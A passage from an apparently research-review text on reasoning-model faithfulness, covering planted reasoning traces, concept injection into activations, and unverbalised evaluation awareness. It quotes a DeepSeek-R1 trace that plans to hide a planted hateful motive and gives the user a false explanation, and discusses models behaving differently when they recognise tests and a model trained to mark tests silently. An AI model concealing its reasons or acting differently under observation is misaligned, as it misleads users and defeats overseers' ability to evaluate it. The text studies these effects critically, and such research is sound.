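A model can report the planted reason only if it still has access to it. Chat software often removes earlier traces before the next turn, and Hao and colleagues don't specify whether their main runs kept them. At least some runs did, since one of DeepSeek-R1's follow-up traces refers back to excluding Einstein out of resentment towards humanity. Another explanation, which the judge scored as disclosure, mentions an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private thinking. Qwen3-235B's 70.9% would also be hard to reach by guessing, though a model could easily guess some of the reasons, such as Coca-Cola's sugar content. Repeating the follow-up with the trace deleted would show how often an explanation matches the planted reason by chance.

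Hao and colleagues say that models "systematically conceal" the influence. Their best evidence is the follow-up trace that recalls the resentment. In it, the model writes that it can't reveal such an irrational bias, plans an academic-sounding explanation, and adds that "the user must never know". It then tells the user that Einstein's main work came too early in the century. This is much stronger evidence of concealment than an answer that leaves out the reason, because the trace contains both the reason and a plan to withhold it. A second trace calls Einstein's omission "intentionally provocative" and looks for ways to justify it, but contains no plan to hide the reason.

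In both conversations, the model received a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) stating that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without the model's permission. The planted text also described the omission as "not the user's request, but my own decision". Together, these set up a character with a shameful motive and private thoughts, and a model continuing text in that character's voice might well write about plans to keep the motive secret. The paper doesn't report how often such plans appeared.

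The privacy instruction may also have affected the main results. The explanation that mentions an "emotionally charged instruction" also tells the user, in wording similar to the system prompt's, that the model has a private think section "which you can't see". If all the runs included that prompt, the low disclosure rates partly measure how models treat text they have been told is private. Running the experiment without the instruction would settle this.

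Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons about four times as often as extreme ones on the same questions. The content of a reason evidently affects whether the model repeats it, so lack of access to the trace can't fully explain why the model leaves reasons out. The model could be deliberately concealing the extreme reasons, but the difference could also result from training that discourages hateful statements, without the model representing the user as someone to mislead.

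A model could also hide two things here, the reason for omitting Einstein and the fact that somebody planted it. A model that takes the planted text as its own can hide the reason, but it can't hide an intrusion it hasn't recognised. The most accurate explanation would be that someone else's text in the trace told the model to omit Einstein, but the scoring could fail this answer because it requires the model to attribute the reason to its own decision. The explanation that admitted to the "emotionally charged instruction" called it "a critical error on my part", which disclosed the influence but was wrong about where the instruction came from. The experiment measures whether the planted text influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it, but not whether the model recognised it as planted.

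### The same text in three places

Hao and colleagues also tested whether the location of the planted text matters. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and placed the same hateful instruction to avoid Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. The model left Lincoln off the list each time, but it described the instruction differently depending on where it appeared.

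| Where the text was | How the trace described it | What the model told the user |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user wants Lincoln left out | The user had asked for the omission |
| System prompt | "The assistant's think section" mentions avoiding Lincoln | The list used particular historical criteria |
| Trace | It is the model's own decision | The list emphasised other kinds of importance |

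They conclude that only text in the trace leads the model to treat the reason as its own. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one question and one model, and the wording of the prompts may explain some of it. In the system prompt, the order came right after a sentence about the model's "think section", and that sentence probably supplied the phrase the model used. The planted text included the words "my own decision", so repeating them is weak evidence that the model had adopted the decision. There is stronger evidence in one of the Einstein conversations, where DeepSeek-R1 added that it felt "satisfied with this rebellion".

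DeepSeek-R1 gave a false explanation even without this adoption, when the order was in the system prompt and its trace attributed the order to "the assistant". It named the real source only when the order was in the user's message, where the user could already see it.

### Sycophancy and dishonesty in the activations

Hao and colleagues then looked for signs of deception in the activations of Qwen3-8B, the model that disclosed least. Following earlier work on character traits, they built a direction for each trait by contrasting activations from pairs of examples with and without it. Of nine traits, they kept three whose directions were roughly independent: sycophantic, evil and dishonest. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of the follow-up prompt and their average over the explanation it then wrote. They projected these activations onto each direction and reported the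 match as a correlation. With extreme reasons, the highest correlations for any item were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. The highest values with plausible reasons were almost the same.

The researchers interpret this as a systematic pattern behind the false explanations. But a sycophancy direction should respond to flattering, accommodating text whether or not it is true. DeepSeek-R1's false explanation about Einstein begins by calling the question excellent and telling the user they are "absolutely right" to notice his absence. If Qwen3-8B wrote in a similar style, its tone alone could produce the match with sycophancy. The weakest of the three matches was with dishonesty, the trait most relevant to concealment.

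The paper also doesn't report the same measurement for honest explanations. The Newton control would be a good comparison, because the models answered an almost identical question with a true reason. If the sycophancy direction were just as active there, it would have little to do with hiding a reason. A rough comparison is already possible between extreme and plausible reasons. Qwen3-8B disclosed plausible reasons 14 times as often as extreme ones, but the correlations barely differed.

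The researchers didn't steer the model, so even a clear difference between true and false explanations would only be a correlation. If removing the dishonesty direction made the model disclose more often, that still wouldn't prove that the model intended to deceive, because the same direction might control how readily it repeats unpleasant text.

### Do models notice that someone has changed their reasoning?

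Earlier work on tampered reasoning studied errors more than disclosure. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning on arithmetic problems and changed digits in the results. They gave the altered text to five models under the words "Below is your previous thought". The text was in the user's message, not in the trace, and the description was false for four of the five models because DeepSeek-R1 had written the original reasoning.

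On one multiplication, they changed a single digit of the product. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the steps again and reached a final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered result. Its written steps supported one answer and it gave another. The researchers scored such cases with:

compromising rate = T / (2T − C)

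T is the number of altered digits, and C is the number the model copied. With one altered digit, the rate is 1 if the model copies it and 0.5 if it doesn't. On a set of at most six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, and o3-mini averaged 0.50. These samples are far too small to rank the models.

Models corrected the result more often when more digits had changed, and some mentioned the error. One noted a $3,000 difference from the earlier result and concluded that the previous reasoning contained a small mistake. It recognized that a number was wrong, but not that the reasoning had been tampered with. OpenAI's o1 found "a small slip" in "your workings", attributing the text to the user despite the label. This fits what DeepSeek-R1 did with the order about Lincoln in the user's message.

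Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested more directly whether models recognize tampering. They gave four open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, their own traces on science, mathematics and general academic questions, after altering half of the traces. Without a warning, the models didn't comment on the changes, even when half of the trace was missing or another model had written all of it. When the prompt warned that someone might have altered the trace, the models' accuracy in telling whether it had been altered was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant.

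The models caught obvious changes most often. In another test, the researchers told the models that a sentence had been inserted and asked where. On the general academic questions, the models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They found deleted or paraphrased steps only a few per cent of the time. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell below chance when the rainforest sentence was replaced with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning. The models detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that models notice odd reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning.

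This makes it more plausible that the models in the Einstein experiment treated the planted text as their own. But a model that had been warned might well have identified the text as planted, because hatred of humans in a list of scientists is at least as out of place as a rainforest.

Stronger models can sometimes do better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which each model had a stable preference. They then planted thinking that argued for the other option, let the model finish, and asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on planted and genuine text, was 67.6%, so it identified about 35% of the planted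 thinking. With the most helpful prompting, this rose to 95%.

Opus returned to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, but these were often not the cases where it identified the planted text. In 25% of all cases it resisted the planted argument but said the text was its own, and in 11% it disowned the text but followed the argument anyway. Resistance alone is therefore poor evidence of recognition, since a model may return to the option it usually prefers. The models' reports are also imperfect evidence because they seem to depend partly on writing style. When another model rephrased the planted thinking, Anthropic's models disowned it much more often but resisted it about as much as before.

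These figures are also weak evidence of what a model would mention unprompted. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked them to continue. Of the 14 models, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they rarely did. Anthropic doesn't let outsiders write in Opus's real trace, so its planted thinking was visible text in its response, with its normal reasoning switched off. Opus may find foreign text easier or harder to recognise in the real trace.

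## Can models report a concept injected into their activations?

When a model writes that the line naming D looks wrong, nobody knows in advance whether its activations represent that line as misleading. Concept injection avoids this problem by having researchers create the internal state themselves. They add the vector for a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know what they added, so they can mark the answer right or wrong. This makes concept injection the most direct test of whether a model's report matches its internal state, although the state is artificial.

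### Making and injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, ran the test on nine Claude models. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average for other words:

v = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about [another word].")

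The subtraction removes what all such prompts share and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. If the bread prompt produces the activation (2, 5) and the average is (2, 1), the vector is (0, 4). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (0, 8) to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at each token the researcher selects.

The model first reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model answers. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and counted one as correct only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

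The last condition stops a model from getting credit for reading its own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed the strange word, which anyone reading the answer could also have noticed.

Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting it, because adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the model is writing. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluators wrote the start of the model's answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and left only the word for the model to fill in. The injected word was the most likely continuation for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron, even though the test did not require either model to determine whether there was an injection.

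A bread vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it does not by itself explain why the model says "yes". Lindsey argues that the model must have registered some fact about its state, perhaps only that it was unusual in context. The evidence for this is indirect because the experiment does not identify the representation of that fact.

### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. The other models did worse, and their performance did not closely follow their general ability. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, and did no better than chance overall.

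Opus 4.1 reported concepts best when they were injected at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. It usually missed weaker injections. Stronger ones could dominate its answer. For example, the vegetables vector made it write that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Some failures resemble the silent influence described in earlier sections. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting the concept even though it had clearly affected the text: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

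Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 answer yes. Injecting them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no did not make it answer yes more often. Random vectors had to be much larger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus detected only 9 of 100.

The model seemed to recognise injected concepts much less often without the warning about injected thoughts. When Lindsey instead asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Misleading hints usually come without a warning, so the 20% success rate with the warning probably overstates how often a model would notice something comparable unprompted.

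### Injected concepts, visible text and planted words

A model might mistake an injected concept for a word in its input. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then had the model either say what word it was thinking about or copy the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected concept therefore hadn't replaced the text. Removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse at the task.

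Lindsey's prefill experiment is closer to the tests of planted reasoning, because it asks whether a model recognises words that someone else wrote for it. It works as follows:

1. Show the model a sentence and ask what word comes to mind.
2. Write an unrelated reply in the model's place, such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Claude models typically say that a word planted in their reply was an accident. When Lindsey injected a vector for the planted word, "bread", while the model was reading the original sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for choosing it. A vector for an unrelated word did not reduce the denials as much, and injecting the matching vector after the planted reply did not have a similar effect. Injection was most effective at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting at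 the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

This is good evidence that the model's statement about a planted word depends on its earlier activations and not only on the visible text. Lindsey interprets those activations as a record of what the model had intended to say. A simpler possibility is that the injection makes the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" looks like a reasonable reply when the model rereads the conversation. Either way, the experiment shows that a model's denial that it chose a word can have a basis in its activations, and that changing those activations can make the model claim words it did not choose.

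### A signal that fades before the output

In Lindsey's main test, the vector is still present when the model answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed text. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A model stores some of its computations for each token so that later tokens can use them through attention, and the only remaining traces of the concept were in those stored computations.

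The probability that the model's next word would be "yes" was 0.2% with no injection and 0.3% with an injection, averaged over nine concepts. Someone who only sampled the model's answers would almost always see a denial.

To look for a signal inside the model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

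P(token at layer ℓ) = exp(token's score at layer ℓ) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no". If an intermediate layer gives them scores of 3 and 1, the probability of "yes" is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. If the last layer gives them scores of 1 and 4, the probability of "yes" is 5%. The model answers "no", although its intermediate state favoured "yes".

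In Qwen, the steering covered layers 21 to 42 of 64, and the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48. After an injection, it approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, where the difference from clean runs was largest, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models denied an injection that had taken place, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, and later layers lowered it again. On unrelated questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio, so a general preference for "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

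The results show that information related to the injection is present in these models and has little effect on their answers. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models know about the injection and suppress the knowledge. The logit lens takes activations from intermediate layers and interprets them with a matrix meant for the final layer's output. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 could therefore be evidence that the last layers combine with other evidence, rather than a conclusion that they reverse.

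### Changing the prompt or the model

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave Qwen a document explaining how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The average probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection it rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so a greater general tendency to say "yes" explains little of the increase.

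The same document had a very different effect on another model. The table shows the average of accuracy on injected trials and accuracy on clean trials. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Accurate information about the experiment wasn't necessary either. The smaller Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said researchers had altered its weights. It reached 84% when the prompt gave meaningless filler text and then asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. But as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, the model could answer that question just because the concept was prominent, without detecting any interference.

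They suggest, but did not test, that later training may teach models to deny having unusual inner states. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. When they removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B's activations, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

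Although later training hides the ability, it also seems to make a model's claims to detect a thought more informative, as well as rarer. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Macar, Yang and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some internal features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many other features that each weakly suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a clean run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This drop is causal evidence that the report depends on how the model processes the injection.

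### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts and found that models detected an injection much more often than they correctly named the concept. At its best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B claimed an injection in 53.9% of usable responses. Its rate of correct naming was no higher than 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

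They argue that the models detect that something is wrong but not what it is, then guess a common, concrete word. The wrong guesses alone can't establish this, because looking only at them excludes the trials in which the model might have had access to the concept. Stopping the steering before Qwen began its answer provides better evidence. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often, particularly after injections in later layers. Correct names also came later in its answers than wrong ones, as if continued steering had gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

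Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about the concept can survive after the steering stops. They asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine and used the logit lens to read its choice. Perfect accuracy on nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of information. Qwen's choices carried 1.05 bits with the document about introspection and 1.66 bits under the best prompt. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time under that prompt, but never "cats" or "bread".

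Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree and add that the information was greatest under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. Picking "programming" from a list is therefore evidence that the model encodes the concept, but not that it recognises it.

### Does the model say yes to everything?

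In smaller models, apparent detection of an injected concept can be entirely a bias towards answering "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the score for "yes" rose relative to "no" when they asked the model about the injection. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", they could tell injected trials from clean ones with up to 97.3% accuracy. But the injections had almost the same effect on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In one setting, "yes" rose relative to "no" by 3.19 on the injection question and 3.22 on the factual questions. Across all settings, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999.

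Large models also show some bias towards answering "yes". At one injection layer and strength where Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B detected injections well, the model also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate, so a bias towards "yes" could explain only part of the result.

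Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that a model could not answer correctly just by tending to say "yes". They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The small Llama model chose correctly up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When two sentences had injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). It could do this only when the injection was in the early layers. The model therefore had usable information about the injection's location and strength, even though its yes-or-no answers reflected none of it.

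These questions presuppose an injection, so the model could succeed just because a distorted sentence attracts more attention. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models to name which of ten tokens had received a concept vector, or to answer "none". The models located the injection in 44% to 66% of trials on average and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of clean trials. The rates would probably be lower for arbitrary concepts, since the researchers kept only the 300 that worked best in each model.

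The researchers found that two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, had different effects on the answer. "Router" heads helped determine which position the model named, while "gate" heads affected whether it named one. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a clean run, the model named positions less often, even if the router heads still carried the location. This is an example of a model having the information needed for a report without making one.

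### Mistaking the source

A model could detect a disturbance without knowing where it came from. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's test. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through text alone, using a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

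Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had distinguished injected trials from clean ones fairly well. But when their only options were "injection" and "no injection", they often called the text manipulation an injection. This isn't a very damaging mistake, since neither option described what had happened. When given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also failed.

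Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may have been detecting irregularity in general. The failure is surprising because the models could have spotted the manipulation without introspecting, by reading the order to be obsessed in the user's message. Some of the models may have preferred one of the three answers, in which case the test provides little evidence of what they detected.

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. In their view, a model has introspective access to an internal change if its report depends on that change through an internal route and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "introspection", which matters less for faithfulness than what the model claims. In all of these experiments, "something unusual is happening" could be accurate even when "someone injected a thought"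 was not.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models that process images could distinguish an injected concept from what they saw. Only Gemma-3-27B could reliably name the injected concepts. In 34.7% of injection trials with a blank grey image, it detected and named the concept without also claiming to see it. It raised three false alarms in 972 trials with no injection.

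The success rate fell to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object, and asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced it to zero. Under a paraphrased prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the images of objects, although the researchers had injected nothing. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. A low rate of false alarms under one prompt therefore does not guarantee that a model's reports are reliable under another.

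How a concept entered the model also seemed to matter. The table gives some of the results for Gemma with a grey image.

| What the researchers added, and where | Said it saw the concept | Said there was an injected thought |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, while the model wrote its answer | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Concept, among the image tokens in the language model | 46.7% | 0% |
| Concept, inside the vision encoder | 43.3% | 0% |
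| Random vector, among the image tokens | 0% | 46.0% |

When a meaningful concept was injected through the part of Gemma that handles images, the model treated it as part of the image. It reported an injection through this route only when the disturbance had no clear meaning. The experiments also differed in layer, strength and type of vector, so the route may not be the only cause of these results. Still, they suggest that false content is harder to recognize as foreign when it resembles normal input.

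### How much applies to misleading text?

Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections through a mismatch between their activations and the context, such as a bread vector in a conversation that never mentions bread. If so, a misleading sentence in the prompt might not produce a similar signal, because the sentence is part of the context. When a model reads "The correct answer is D", its activations change in the way training has prepared them to, and they fit the words in the prompt.

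Zou and colleagues have a small piece of evidence for this. They put the concept words themselves in the ten positions, with no injection, and the models rarely identified the position as altered. The detection mechanism evidently responds differently to a mention of a concept than to an injected vector for it, if it responds to text at all.

The sceptical interpretation of these experiments is more compatible with a link between detecting injected concepts and recognising misleading input. If models detect irregularity in general, as Singh and colleagues suggest, the same ability might respond to strange text as well as strange activations. It would then help models notice crude manipulation, such as an instruction in the middle of a bank statement, but would help much less with a plausible clinical claim or a professor's opinion, which can mislead a model without being out of place.

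A false sentence can still conflict with the answer the model would otherwise have given, and the prefill experiment suggests that models can use such conflicts. Opus disowned "bread" partly because its earlier activations didn't match the word. A model might doubt "The correct answer is D" in a similar way if its activations already favour gout, but it would then be disagreeing with the sentence, not recognising that it was planted.

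Training can also affect the two kinds of report differently. In Macar, Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo first reported injections reliably after training on preferred and rejected responses. Dhoot and colleagues found that the same kind of training made a closely related OLMo model more likely to conceal a textual cue it had followed. The two studies used different measures, but their results are a reason not to treat success at reporting injected concepts as a sign that a model will be open about misleading text.

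The finding that applies best to misleading input is that a model can deny detecting a concept even when its internal signal for that concept is strong. Injecting words like "bread" cannot show whether misleading text produces such a signal.

Researchers could adapt the method by injecting a vector for "this statement is misleading", built from matched true and false cues. In a version of the ten-sentence test, they would show the model ten honest statements, inject the vector at one of them, and ask which statement, if any, it would leave out of a diagnosis. Asking directly whether a statement is misleading would repeat the problem with naming, since the vector might make the word "misleading" more likely without any judgement about the input. If the model consistently chose the statement where the vector was injected, and vectors for unrelated concepts did not have the same effect, its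 distrust would depend on a state that the researchers had set.

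## Can a model recognise a staged test without saying so?

Developers often test a model by placing it in an invented situation that they present as real. For example, an evaluator might tell a model that it runs a company's email, add messages saying that the company will soon replace it, and check whether it resorts to blackmail. The scenario is misleading input because the company doesn't exist, and the model states its recognition of this if it remarks in its trace that it is probably being tested. Researchers call such remarks verbalised evaluation awareness. Developers count them because a model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users, so its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour with them.

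### Fewer mentions but better recognition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Claude models in simulated research jobs, and Anthropic published the results in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI counted how often each model mentioned, unprompted, that it was being evaluated. It also asked the models to tell its simulations from real conversations, shown one at a time or in pairs.

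| Model | Mentioned being evaluated unprompted | Recognised a single simulation when asked | Picked the simulation from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests almost four fifths less often than Opus 4.5, yet when asked, it recognised single simulations more than three times as often. The fall in mentions is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.6 recognises fewer tests. But the models' answers don't show what they recognised during the task, because the question could have prompted a judgement they hadn't already made.

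The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% may also overstate the improvement. A model can recognise more simulations just by labelling more conversations as evaluations, including real ones, and AISI's summary doesn't report a false alarm rate. Choosing from a pair removes this problem, and on that test accuracy rose only from 72% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

How often models mention being tested also depends on the scenario. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw so many mentions in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports almost no mentions from most open-weight models in scenarios like the blackmail one. Capable models that did show awareness stopped showing it when the system prompt no longer included instructions to reflect on their own thinking.

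How often researchers find stated recognition also depends on whether they read full or summarised traces. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a judge model found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full traces but only 2.6% of summarised traces, and weaker signs in 53% and 29% respectively. The weaker signs included remarks that the prompt was an attempt at manipulation, which would count as stated recognition of misleading input even if the model never suspected a test.

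Tests with planted cues are also staged, so a model could recognise the test instead of the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) checked 15 models for this. In 11 of them, fewer than 5% of traces in any condition treated the interaction as an evaluation. Such remarks are too rare to explain much of what models write about cues, but the Opus comparison is a reason not to assume that unstated recognition is equally rare.

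### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Anthropic used steering to try to make Opus 4.6 less aware of being tested. It recorded activations for a sentence describing an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, subtracted those for a sentence describing an AI talking with a user, and steered the model against the difference. In automated audits, the model mentioned testing less often and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because it cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Random vectors and three other vectors for similar contrasts had much smaller effects.

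In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Opus 4.6's misaligned behaviour stayed near zero even when steering sharply reduced how often it mentioned being tested. These results don't suggest that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also consider this with real users.

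The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against features for "fake or suspicious content" reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. This result is similarly ambiguous, because those features could represent a suspicion that the scenario is fake, or they could help a model detect a real person with bad intentions.

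Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Abdelnabi and Salem warn in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences. When they steered open models towards or away from test awareness, the effect on safety varied in size and direction between models.

Another approach is to add or delete statements about being tested in the model's reasoning trace. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning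 models.

Both findings may be right, since one concerns covert actions and the other concerns answers. Knecht and colleagues' result is also better evidence about the statement than about the recognition, because deleting "this looks like a test" leaves the scenario in the prompt, and any internal state that the scenario produced could still affect the answer. Macar and colleagues similarly found that removing statements about self-preservation barely affected decisions to blackmail.

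Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can keep a learned response to tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. They used models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the main model's reasoning until they detected no mention of testing, and the model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points.

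The natural rate of silent recognition may be much lower. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness*, a forum study of similar models, found that by default the models nearly always said so when they recognised a test. Significant unstated awareness could appear when the researcher told them to answer without reasoning, which gave them nowhere to state it.

### When a probe and the trace disagree

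To detect any recognition that a model doesn't state, researchers need evidence beyond its text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what a probe found in the activations of six open models with what the models wrote. The researchers built the probe from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer in each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

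They then ran each model three times on 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark and had a judge score any mention of being tested from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. Across questions, the probe's score was almost unrelated to the judge's, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no better than that of random directions.

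However, the correlation could hardly have been high, because mentions were so rare. In Olmo3-32B, which mentioned testing most often, 6.1% of outputs scored above zero. If each output is counted separately, even a probe that ranked all of these above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% of outputs scored above zero, the limit would be about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is more informative, but it also relies on few mentions.

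Steering the models towards the "evaluator" side of the probe raised the average judge score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the probe's direction can affect what they write. But a high probe score on a benchmark question may reflect the question's format rather than a model recognising a test without saying so.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests whether probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B respond to a prompt's format. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark items against ordinary chat, labelled 94.5% of real users' requests as evaluations after a model had rewritten them in benchmark format. It labelled none of the conversational test items as evaluations. Devbunova then trained a new probe on test items and user requests in both formats, and the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%.

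The new probe also identified every conversational test item, which is suspicious because each item was only the opening turn of a benchmark dialogue, with little to show that it came from a test. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset's style.

### A model that marks tests silently

Researchers could settle what a probe detects if they knew, prompt by prompt, when a model had recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide this with a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the section sign, §, in its response when it recognises a test, but to leave the recognition out of its trace. The training had three steps:

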